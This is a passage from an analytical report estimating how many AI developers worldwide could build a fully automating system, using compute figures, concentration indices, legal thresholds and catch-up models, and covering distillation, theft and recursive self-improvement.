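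These teams have also learned to use limited compute more efficiently. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute" and had to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2026) also reported that DeepSeek's backers claimed to have trained its January 2025 reasoning model for only $6 million. That can't cover much besides training, and most of the research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied went to experiments. But efficient methods let a company run more experiments with the same chips.

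Meituan claims to have trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on Chinese processors. If so, American export controls can slow a Chinese developer but cannot stop it from training a large model. Cheap electricity is a weaker advantage. China has invested heavily in power generation and transmission, and new American data centres often face local opposition, but Huawei's data centre at Horinger has plenty of power and too few chips to use it. It illustrates a point Zilan Qian of the research organisation GovAI makes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that people who think China is about to win often mistake resources for useful capabilities.

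The Chinese government could try to overcome the shortage by giving one project the chips now spread among many companies. Of the 4.6 million H100e that IFP counted in October 2026, about 1 million were in foreign clouds, beyond Beijing's direct control. The other 3.6 million are about half of what OpenAI may have at the end of the year. A project with only half of those 3.6 million would have about as much compute as OpenAI was using in December 2025.

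In the earlier worked example, 3.6 million H100e could match the hours of the whole US workforce, which is roughly a fifth the size of China's. But a pooled project would have to take chips from services that hundreds of millions of people use. It would also have to get Nvidia and Huawei chips at many sites to work together and persuade rival teams to share their methods.

Beijing shows little sign of planning this. State funds and related institutions provide about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI but 47% of investment in chips and servers. Banks, most of them state-owned, provide another 14% of the investment in chips and servers. Rhodium Group expects even a more aggressive state programme to focus on chips instead of frontier laboratories. More domestic chips would make pooling easier later, and the government might change its mind if it thought an American company was close to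 full automation.

Limited compute is also the main reason to doubt that a Chinese company could build such a system soon. Developers that follow others need fewer experiments, and a Chinese company would lose that advantage if it tried to get there first. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the Chinese developers' lag could grow to nine months as the United States restricts chip rentals and American developers make distillation harder.

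A constant lag would matter more if AI sped up research in the United States. At twice the historical rate, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, seven months would bring as much progress as fourteen months used to. Chinese developers have also reported that their models speed up their research, so they may gain some of the same benefit, though they have fewer chips to run the models on.

If the system arrives within the next two or three years, a Chinese company is therefore unlikely to build it first, but could build one soon afterwards. If an American company sold such a system and Chinese developers stayed six to ten months behind, one of them would match it within a year. An American company that kept its system private and used it to improve its own research would be much harder to follow.

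### Full automation or wide deployment

Chinese companies might be less interested in automating most labour than in putting today's models into as many products as possible. Alibaba provides some evidence of this. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* reports that Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, left after a disagreement with the chief executive, Eddie Wu, who wanted to push commercialisation. ByteDance can make money from AI without building a system that replaces an engineer. Its video generator, Seedance, has greatly reduced the cost of making short dramas. About 128,000 of them appeared in the first quarter of 2026, nearly four times as many as in the whole of 2025, and more than 95% were AI-generated. Their producers then buy advertisements on ByteDance's video app, Douyin.

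The start-ups behave more like OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot has demonstrated Kimi K3 designing a working computer chip over several hours without human help, and Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as a model for long tasks. Z.ai has also shifted from custom installations for customers such as government agencies and banks to selling general access to its models. Custom installations fell from 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

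DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute to train models and the rest to serve customers. Anthropic divides its compute spending in much the same way. DeepSeek seems to care more about its next model than its current sales. But it also needs fewer chips for customers because other companies run its open models for most of them, which may partly explain the split.

Wide deployment and full automation may require much of the same work. If models need to learn on the job, ByteDance and Alibaba already have the customers. China also has a strong robotics industry for automating physical jobs. Its supply chains can make advanced hardware cheaply, and Unitree, a maker of humanoid robots, had an adjusted profit of about $87 million when it applied to list in Shanghai, while many of its competitors lose money (Fortune (2026)). An American company with the best model might still need Chinese robots,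 or years to develop its own, before it could automate most labour.

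## How many developers there are, by different tests

Mistral, a French company, is probably the developer closest to the frontier outside the United States and China. The Gulf states, South Korea and Japan plan large data centres, but none has a model among the leaders on the main tests. Worldwide, the count ranges from two to about fifteen developers, depending on what a developer must have done to qualify.

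### Candidates outside the two countries

In October 2026 Mistral launched Large 4, which has a trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time. Mistral claims that the model significantly outperforms any open-weight model from the United States or Europe (Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms" any open-weight models*, 2026). It trained the model from scratch in its own data centres on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, or about 9,500 H100e (The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*). If the chips ran at 30% of their peak training speed for three months, the training run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a twentieth of the figure for xAI's Grok 4.

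It is hard to tell how many months Mistral's Large 4 is behind the leaders. It scored 0% on the tax tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of professional work in which an attempt passes only if it earns at least 95% on the marking scheme. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time. But Moonshot's Kimi K3 also scored 0% and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 only 0.4%, so the tax tasks are too difficult to show whether Mistral is behind the Chinese start-ups.

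Mistral's main shortage is compute. It borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips near Paris, and it has a €1.2 billion deal for facilities in Sweden, according to IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3*. The Paris chips amount to about 35,000 H100e. SpaceXAI, which had the least compute of the five leading American developers, was using 615,000 H100e in December 2025. Renting that many at $2 an hour each would cost nearly $11 billion a year, about three times what Mistral raised in its September funding round. To match even that, Mistral would need much higher revenue, or a government or large company willing to pay the difference.

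The Gulf states could more easily find the money. Europe 2031 lists a planned 5-gigawatt data centre project in the United Arab Emirates and planned data centres totalling 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. If the Emirati project had as many chips per megawatt as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, it would hold about 4.3 million H100e, more than twice what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. But a country that leases its data centres to American companies does not gain a developer of its own. To gain one, a Gulf state would have to get American permission to buy the chips, keep them for its own research, and find a team able to use them well. That team could come from abroad. Mistral AI, for example, announced a tie-up with the Saudi company Humain in August 2026.

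South Korea has 4 gigawatts of announced projects, and its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. It could use that memory to bargain for finished chips, but it would still have to concentrate those chips in one organisation and pay for years of experiments. Japan's planned sites are smaller, with several hundred megawatts each. A 300-megawatt site would hold about 260,000 H100e at Abilene's density, so a Japanese developer would need two or three such sites to match what SpaceXAI was using in 2025.

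Several states could instead pool their resources, most obviously in Europe. Europe 2031 expects all of Europe's AI data centres together to reach only about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, while OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts a year earlier. Even a joint project that took over every AI data centre in Europe would therefore start a year behind OpenAI.

Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious scenario in which Europe raises its share of the world's AI compute from about 5% to 15% by 2031. Europe would then have about 55 gigawatts, compared with the 21 gigawatts projected under current plans. Large sites take years to build, so most of the extra capacity would arrive in 2030 or 2031 even if governments had committed to it in 2026. Europe would also have to use its position in the supply chain, which includes ASML's lithography machines, to obtain more American chips. These projections cover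 only compute, and the participating states would still have to assemble a research team and agree on who would own the model and who could stop its development.

None of these projects is yet a frontier developer. The counts below treat Google DeepMind as American because Google owns it and supplies its chips, although it is based in London and the model table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* assigns it to the United Kingdom. The British government could regulate DeepMind's London staff.

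### Published counts

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make frontier or near-frontier models. He named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Meta and xAI as possible additions. The Chinese company was DeepSeek, which he said would need far more chips to stay near the frontier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", without giving a figure or a list. The number of Chinese companies with strong models has certainly grown since the interview, but Amodei was also describing a different milestone. By powerful AI he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", well beyond a near-frontier model of early 2025.

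The phrase also matters to Amodei's argument, so it should not be treated as an independent estimate. He thinks a pause is infeasible, and that a careful company can reduce the danger by setting an example for others. If only Anthropic and one rival could build powerful AI, an agreement between them might be enough to stop its development, and the case for Anthropic to keep building would be weaker.

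Other published counts are lower. In May 2026, Second Thoughts judged that five companies could afford a cutting-edge model and that only two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were setting the pace. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only the five American companies with the most compute, but its definition of frontier developers also includes those with less compute whose models are globally competitive, such as the leading Chinese laboratories.

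Counts of models are less useful than counts of developers because they depend heavily on which models qualify. Akimitsu's count of 164 frontier models released in 2025 puts China ahead, with 79 models to the US's 68. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the US ahead for the same year, with 50 major models to China's 30, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*.

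### Legal thresholds

Two laws identify the most advanced developers by the size of their training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Epoch AI searched in 2025 for every publicly disclosed model above the European threshold and found 33. They came from 12 developers.

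| Country | Developers (number of models) | Total models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
| China | Z.ai (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

This list is a poor guide to who could build a fully automating system. It includes Aramco, an oil company whose Metabrain model barely exceeded the threshold, and Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. DeepSeek, the only Chinese company on Amodei's 2024 list, is missing because it had trained strong models with less compute. A threshold based on FLOP will tend to miss the most efficient developers.

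Many of the figures are also uncertain. When a company had not disclosed enough about a model, Epoch AI often inferred the model's training compute from its test scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was almost five times too high. Epoch AI found another 22 models that were probably below the threshold but could have been above it.

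The number of companies the European law covers could grow quickly, since a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would now cost about $19 million on the assumptions used earlier for Grok 4, which is cheap for a large company. The European Commission has said that only "a handful of companies" develop systemic-risk models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Commission's voluntary code for complying with the Act, assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. They warned in July 2025 that hundreds of models could cross the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise it or to consider capabilities as well.

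Only two of Epoch AI's 33 models, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above California's higher threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Claude estimate was speculative. Several of the strongest models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no estimate. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $190 million, which all five leading American developers can easily afford, so all five have probably passed the threshold by now.

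SB 53 places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The law uses the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can escape those duties for a while. Z.ai's annualised sales passed $500 million only during 2026, so if it trained a large enough model, it might count as a large developer in 2027 but not in 2026. California must review these definitions every year because more companies are likely to cross the compute threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

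### Effective numbers

A simple count gives a company with one marginal model the same weight as OpenAI. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), used earlier to compare chip suppliers, gives larger participants more weight. If *s* is each participant's share of the total, written as a fraction,

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Twenty equal developers would score 500, and dividing 10,000 by that score gives back the effective number, 20.

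Akimitsu's concentration score for developers, based on the models they released in 2025, is about 490, which is equivalent to 20 developers with equal shares. The score for countries rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to a fall from 3.4 countries with equal shares to 1.8. Akimitsu concludes that AI development is competitive among companies but concentrated in two countries.

The 2026 figure is very sensitive to small changes because it covers only 23 models released by July, and Akimitsu calls it provisional. If each model belongs to one country, a score of 5,539 means that three countries must have 16, 6 and 1 models. Moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the score by 340 points. The score for 2025, the last complete year, is between 4,000 and 4,200, equivalent to about 2.4 countries with equal shares.

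Two countries with equal shares would score exactly 5,000. The early 2026 score is higher, so if that figure is reliable, one country released more than half of the models. This does not support the idea that two equal powers now share the field.

The larger problem is that Akimitsu's method gives every release equal weight, so a company that releases ten modest models counts for ten times as much as one that releases a single leading model. Weighting developers by their compute gives a very different result. The five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 together used about 6.1 million H100e, and their shares give an HHI of about 2,220, equivalent to 4.5 developers of equal size.

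That calculation leaves out China. If the six main Chinese companies had each owned a sixth of China's chips at the end of 2025, including the smuggled ones, the HHI would fall to about 1,400, equivalent to 7 developers with equal shares. This assumption overstates the six companies' share, because other Chinese companies owned some of the chips. Compute is thus roughly three to four and a half times as concentrated among developers as releases are.

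| What each participant has a share of | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, by models released in 2025 | About 490 | 20 |
| Developers, by use on OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Developers, by models above 10²⁵ FLOP, 2025 | 1,368 | 7.3 |
| Developers, by compute, with a generous share for China | About 1,400 | 7 |
| Five American developers, by compute | About 2,220 | 4.5 |
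| Countries, by models released in 2023 | 2,977 | 3.4 |
| Countries, by models released in 2025 | 4,000 to 4,200 | 2.4 |
| Countries, by models released from January to July 2026 | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Countries, by models above 10²⁵ FLOP, 2025 | 6,400 | 1.6 |

Chinese models accounted for about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026 and American models for 33%. But closed models accounted for 96% of model revenue there between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A count weighted by revenue would put American companies far ahead.

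The United States and China also account for nearly all training compute. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* leaves out models without a compute estimate, including several of the leading closed ones. Most of those closed models are American, so including them would probably increase the United States' share.

### Counts by test

The table below applies six tests to developers as of early December 2026, unless a row gives an earlier date. Ranges show where the evidence conflicts.

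| Test | United States | China | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leads now | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Within six months of the leader | 6 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 7 to 10 |
| Within a year of the leader | 6 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 1 | 11 to 15 |
| Has at least 615,000 H100e | 5 to 7 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 5 to 8 |
| Had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Had trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

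Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the three highest-scoring models on Artificial Analysis's general index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 also set a record on Epoch AI's index. On DAYJOB, however, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 8.8%, close to the 9.2% of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and well above the 4.8% of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Surge AI. On that test, Alibaba would replace Google among the top three. DAYJOB is closer than most tests to the work a fully automating system would have to do, but the best models still fail about nine times in ten, so a small improvement can change the order.

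Meta and SpaceXAI join the three American leaders in the six-month group. Amazon only just qualifies, because its Ergo model was already almost six months behind in early December. A developer's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, went from 64 days behind when its weights came out to 93 days a month later, according to a summary of Raschka's comparison in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Amazon will therefore pass the six-month limit within about a week unless it improves Ergo.

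The Chinese entry in that row depends mainly on the choice of test. Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba each have results that put them within about six months of the leader, but Moonshot and Z.ai do worse on harder or private tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored only 1.6% on DAYJOB. Going by those tests would leave Alibaba as the one Chinese company in the group. Mistral might qualify if Large 4 is as good as the company claims.

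Allowing a full year adds DeepSeek, and probably ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan, whose best models have had less independent testing. Thinking Machines Lab might also qualify, since one of its smaller models matched Kimi K3.1 Pro on DAYJOB. But another of its models scored only 20 on the Intelligence Index in November (Artificial Analysis (2026)), compared with the leader's 65.

A developer passes the compute test if it has as much compute as SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Five American companies did. Amazon and Microsoft own more than enough chips, but it is unclear how many their own research teams use. A Chinese company would need about 13% of the 4.6 million H100e available to China in October 2026. ByteDance, which runs the country's busiest AI services, is the most likely to have that many. The threshold is low, since OpenAI may have ten times as much compute by the end of the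 year.

If full automation arrives within two or three years, its builder will probably need a model near the frontier and a very large amount of compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI clearly pass both tests. Amazon might too, and so might a Chinese company with more chips than outsiders realise. That makes five to seven serious candidates to build the system first, nearly all of them American.

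An agreement to prevent anyone from building the system would have to cover more companies, because a developer a year behind the leader could finish the work after the leader stopped. The 11 to 15 developers within a year of the frontier are a better guide to which companies it would need to include. Mistral is the only one of them that neither the US nor China could regulate as a domestic company, though it trains its models on American chips.

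## Whether the number will rise or fall

The number of organisations able to build any given AI system tends to rise, because training a model to a fixed level of capability gets cheaper every year. The number at the leading edge can stay small, because the richest developers benefit from the same savings and keep raising their budgets. The number able to build a fully automating system will therefore probably stay small until somebody builds one, but perhaps for only a year or two after that.

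### A simple model of catching up

Suppose that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability falls by a factor *a* each year, and that a follower has a fraction *f* of the leader's budget. The follower can match today's leader after

ln(1/*f*) ÷ ln(*a*) years

If costs fall threefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can afford the same system after about 2.1 years. If the follower also triples its budget every year, it can buy nine times as much as the year before, and the wait falls to about 1.05 years.

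The value of *a* combines cheaper chips with better software, meaning algorithms and training data. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Software progress is much harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

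The higher estimates include some of the gains from post-training, the stages that come after a model has learned to predict text. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) took a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index and measured how fast the least compute used to reach each score had fallen as new models came out. The median rate was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. But the rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold, and Scher ultimately expected a rate of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A critic who called the method unreliable still forecast that the compute needed for one of the scores would fall 13-fold over the following year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated a rate of about tenfold by comparing individual models, though its comparisons ranged from 2 to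 400.

The table shows how long a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would need at different rates of software progress, after allowing for cheaper chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | *a*, with cheaper chips | Wait with a flat budget | Wait if the budget triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3 | 25 months | 13 months |
| 3× | Older estimate, pre-training only | 4.5 | 18 months | 11 months |
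| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 15 | 10 months | 7 months |
| 20× | Scher's expectation | 30 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 50× | High end of Epoch AI's range | 75 | 6 months | 5 months |

The falling price of using a model, which people sometimes quote instead, is the wrong number for this formula. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, but better algorithms accounted for only about threefold. For some tasks the price has fallen by as much as 900-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that such figures also reflect hardware, pricing and a trade-off in which developers spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. A follower that has to pay for the training doesn't benefit from that trade-off in the same way.

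The central estimate fits the record fairly well. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. The formula gives a wait of seven to ten months for a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget, and Chinese models have trailed released American ones by roughly six to ten months on private tests. This is weak confirmation, because the higher estimates of *a* are partly based on how quickly followers have caught up.

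The formula could be too optimistic about small developers, since it assumes that better software helps everyone equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend held, a developer with a tenth of the compute would get only about 40% of the gain. But the experiments were tiny, so their results may not hold for modern training runs. Gains from better data may also depend less on scale.

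Followers also face a minimum delay that efficiency gains cannot remove. Even a follower that learned all of a rival's methods on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own model.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level with the same money (the performance effect). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. By 2021, almost anyone could afford to match the 2017 result, and a laboratory with $1,000 could train a much better model.

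Full automation requires a fixed level of capability, so the access effect determines how many organisations could build a system that achieves it. The performance effect determines how many organisations lead the field. The number able to build such a system can therefore grow into the dozens while the number of leaders stays at three.

If the follower's budget grows as fast as the leader's, it stays a constant number of months behind. The last column of the table gives that lag when both budgets triple every year. But leaders have increased their spending faster than others, and training costs at the frontier now grow about 3.5-fold a year. Using Epoch AI's best guess for software, a follower that started with a tenth of the leader's budget and increased it only 2.5-fold a year would see its lag grow from about 8 months to 11 over three years.

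Leaders lose this advantage if better performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, citing software that reads handwritten digits, which was more than 99% accurate by the early 2000s. Many ordinary jobs may have such a ceiling. Once a system keeps a company's accounts correctly, a more capable one adds little, so followers can compete on price. A small lead would remain valuable in trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent.

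### Forecasts of model counts

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecast about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 (with a range of 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI first projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that the sizes of other training runs, relative to the largest, would follow roughly the same pattern as in the past.

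The number of known models has fallen short of this projection. With Grok 4, the total is only three, including the two on Epoch AI's list from mid-2025. Secrecy probably explains some of the shortfall, since developers often don't disclose their training compute. But the projection also assumed that training runs would keep getting larger, and GPT-5's was smaller than GPT-4.5's. An earlier extrapolation was also slightly too fast. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) calculated that the top models would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024 if the growth in training compute continued, but the first known model to do so came out in February 2025.

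Even if the forecast of 200 models for 2030 is right, probably only a small share of them will be near the frontier. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $190 million today and would cost less than $60 million in three years if chips kept improving at the current rate. Epoch AI also forecast how many models would use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run, and its median for 2030 was only 11, with scenarios from 3 to 56. Those 11 models could come from 11 developers, or from four if each trained nearly three, the average on the 2025 list. The number of developers near the frontier could therefore be about the same in 2030 as it is now, while many more pass today's thresholds.

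### Open weights, distillation and theft

Open-weight models give newcomers a starting point they could not afford to build. The best have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January, and a newcomer can train one further without paying for the first and most expensive stage. The supply depends on a few companies, which often change their release policies. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that open models were the way forward, but Meta later moved towards closed releases. Baidu moved towards open ones after DeepSeek's success. If the strongest Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, newcomers would have to start from much weaker models.

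Distillation lets a trailing developer train its model on a stronger model's answers without having the stronger model's weights. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, but broad capabilities are harder to transfer. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics test where R1 scored 79.8%, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%.

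Epoch AI concludes from such cases that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. If distillation cut it to a third, the ten-month wait in the table would fall to about five months. The real saving is probably smaller, because the estimates of software progress already include some distillation. A follower also needs its own reinforcement learning to develop strong reasoning, and copying a leader's answers mainly helps it catch up with the leader.

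On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described distillation as "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, and wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure left out the cost of data it had obtained through distillation. *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (Rozen and Vicens, 2026) reports that the agencies said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", wording that stops short of accusing Beijing of directing them.

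Beijing rejected the accusation the next day. The Commerce Ministry called it groundless, accused Washington of seeking a monopoly and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (AP, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). The Foreign Ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance. The Commerce Ministry considers distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

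The two governments are partly arguing about different things, since China's Commerce Ministry defended distillation as a technique, while the US agencies objected to unauthorised access that broke the American companies' terms of use. Anthropic has separately reported distillation attacks by seven Chinese laboratories, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*. Anthropic competes with these companies and the US government has its own interests, but the agencies made specific claims about each company, and none of the six responded to requests for comment from The Next Web or others. It is much less clear that distillation is the "core" of their work. Several of them have published their own efficiency improvements, and a several-fold saving from distillation would not explain how they compete with less than a tenth of the compute.

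Theft would help a follower more than distillation would, because a stolen model needs no training. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte. There is little public evidence of theft. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, according to Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems*, but people can use a model without having a copy of its weights. Without a research team to improve the model, a thief would fall behind again when the owner built a better one.

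### Staff who leave

Researchers take methods with them when they change employers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index in mid-November 2026. Anthropic is the best evidence that a breakaway team can reach the frontier, but an attempt now costs far more. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, cost about $4.6 million. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, whose founders also include former OpenAI employees, compete with companies that spend billions of dollars a month.

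Knowledge also spreads without anyone changing jobs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months. Knowing that something works evidently saves others a lot of time in building it.

These movements do not clearly favour small developers. Researchers also leave poorer laboratories for richer ones. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Leading laboratories can also copy methods that smaller ones publish.

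### Cost, mergers and governments

Rising training costs are the best-documented reason for companies to drop out. If these costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a company that can just afford to train a leading model today will need about twelve times as much money to train one in two years. Financing has not yet stopped the leading companies, and Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. However, smaller companies cannot borrow on the same terms.

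This growth can't continue for long. If OpenAI's compute budget, about $50 billion this year, kept tripling every year, it would reach $1.35 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the whole industry's capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year. Once the leaders' budgets grow more slowly, followers with growing budgets can narrow the gap.

Mergers have removed a few competitors so far. Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in 2023, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff the next year. A merger between Meta's laboratory and SpaceXAI, the two smallest of the five leading American users of compute, would lower the effective number of developers in that group from 4.5 to 3.9. Based on figures for December 2025, the merged laboratory would still have slightly less compute than OpenAI, so the merger could create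 a stronger challenger while reducing the number of developers.

Nationalisation could reduce the count much more, perhaps to one project in each country, but neither government has taken over a leading developer. Export controls applied to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days in June 2026, according to an Anthropic statement listed in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). This was the closest case to nationalisation that year, but it was much milder, because such controls limit who can use a model and leave its developer free to build the next one.

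### Withheld models and automated research

A leader can protect its advantage by not selling its best model. Rivals can't distill a model they have no access to, and Anthropic said the attacks it detected targeted its generally available models, which suggests that restricting access works, at least against distillation. The leader gives up customer income that it needs to pay for compute, but it can still use the model in its own research.

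Recursive self-improvement could then turn a short lead into a lasting one. Suppose a leader's AI doubles the leader's rate of software progress, so that the leader's efficiency improves 100-fold a year while a follower's improves tenfold. If both triple their budgets every year and the follower starts with a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower's lag would double within a year, from about 7 months to more than 14. The gap would keep growing for as long as the leader kept its methods secret and the follower had no comparable AI.

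There is some evidence that this has begun, most directly METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code representing very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But this measures programming, and a company can write much more code without its models improving much faster.

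Whether the process would accelerate depends on the returns to software research. The returns equal 1 if doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency. If they are above 1 and AI does the research, each improvement in AI leads to a faster one. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI notes that many of them assume software progress of only threefold a year, and that they would be higher if progress were faster. But they also credit researchers with gains that may have come from larger training runs, which would make the true returns lower. The essay therefore revises down the likelihood of an explosion, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%.

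*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) examines an extreme case in which, beyond a certain point, better algorithms bring no benefit without more training compute. Even a leader with highly capable automated researchers would have to wait for new data centres, which would give rivals time to respond. The paper also suggests that AI working with a fixed amount of compute might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs. If those methods leaked, they would help the poorest developers most.

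### How long a small count could last

Suppose that a leading developer builds the first fully automating system within two or three years, after spending $100 billion on research. If followers' budgets stay flat, chips keep getting cheaper at the current rate and everyone learns of new methods at the same time, the formula gives these waits:

| Follower's research budget | Software improves 2× a year | 10× a year | 50× a year |
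|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 2.1 years | 0.9 years | 0.5 years |
| $1 billion | 4.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years |
| $100 million | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |

On the middle estimate, the other large American and Chinese companies could build the system within about a year of the leader. Companies the size of Mistral, which raised more than $3 billion in September, could follow less than a year later. After two and a half years, so many organisations could afford the system that listing them would no longer be useful. The waits in the last row are the least reliable, because the smallest developers may gain least from new methods.

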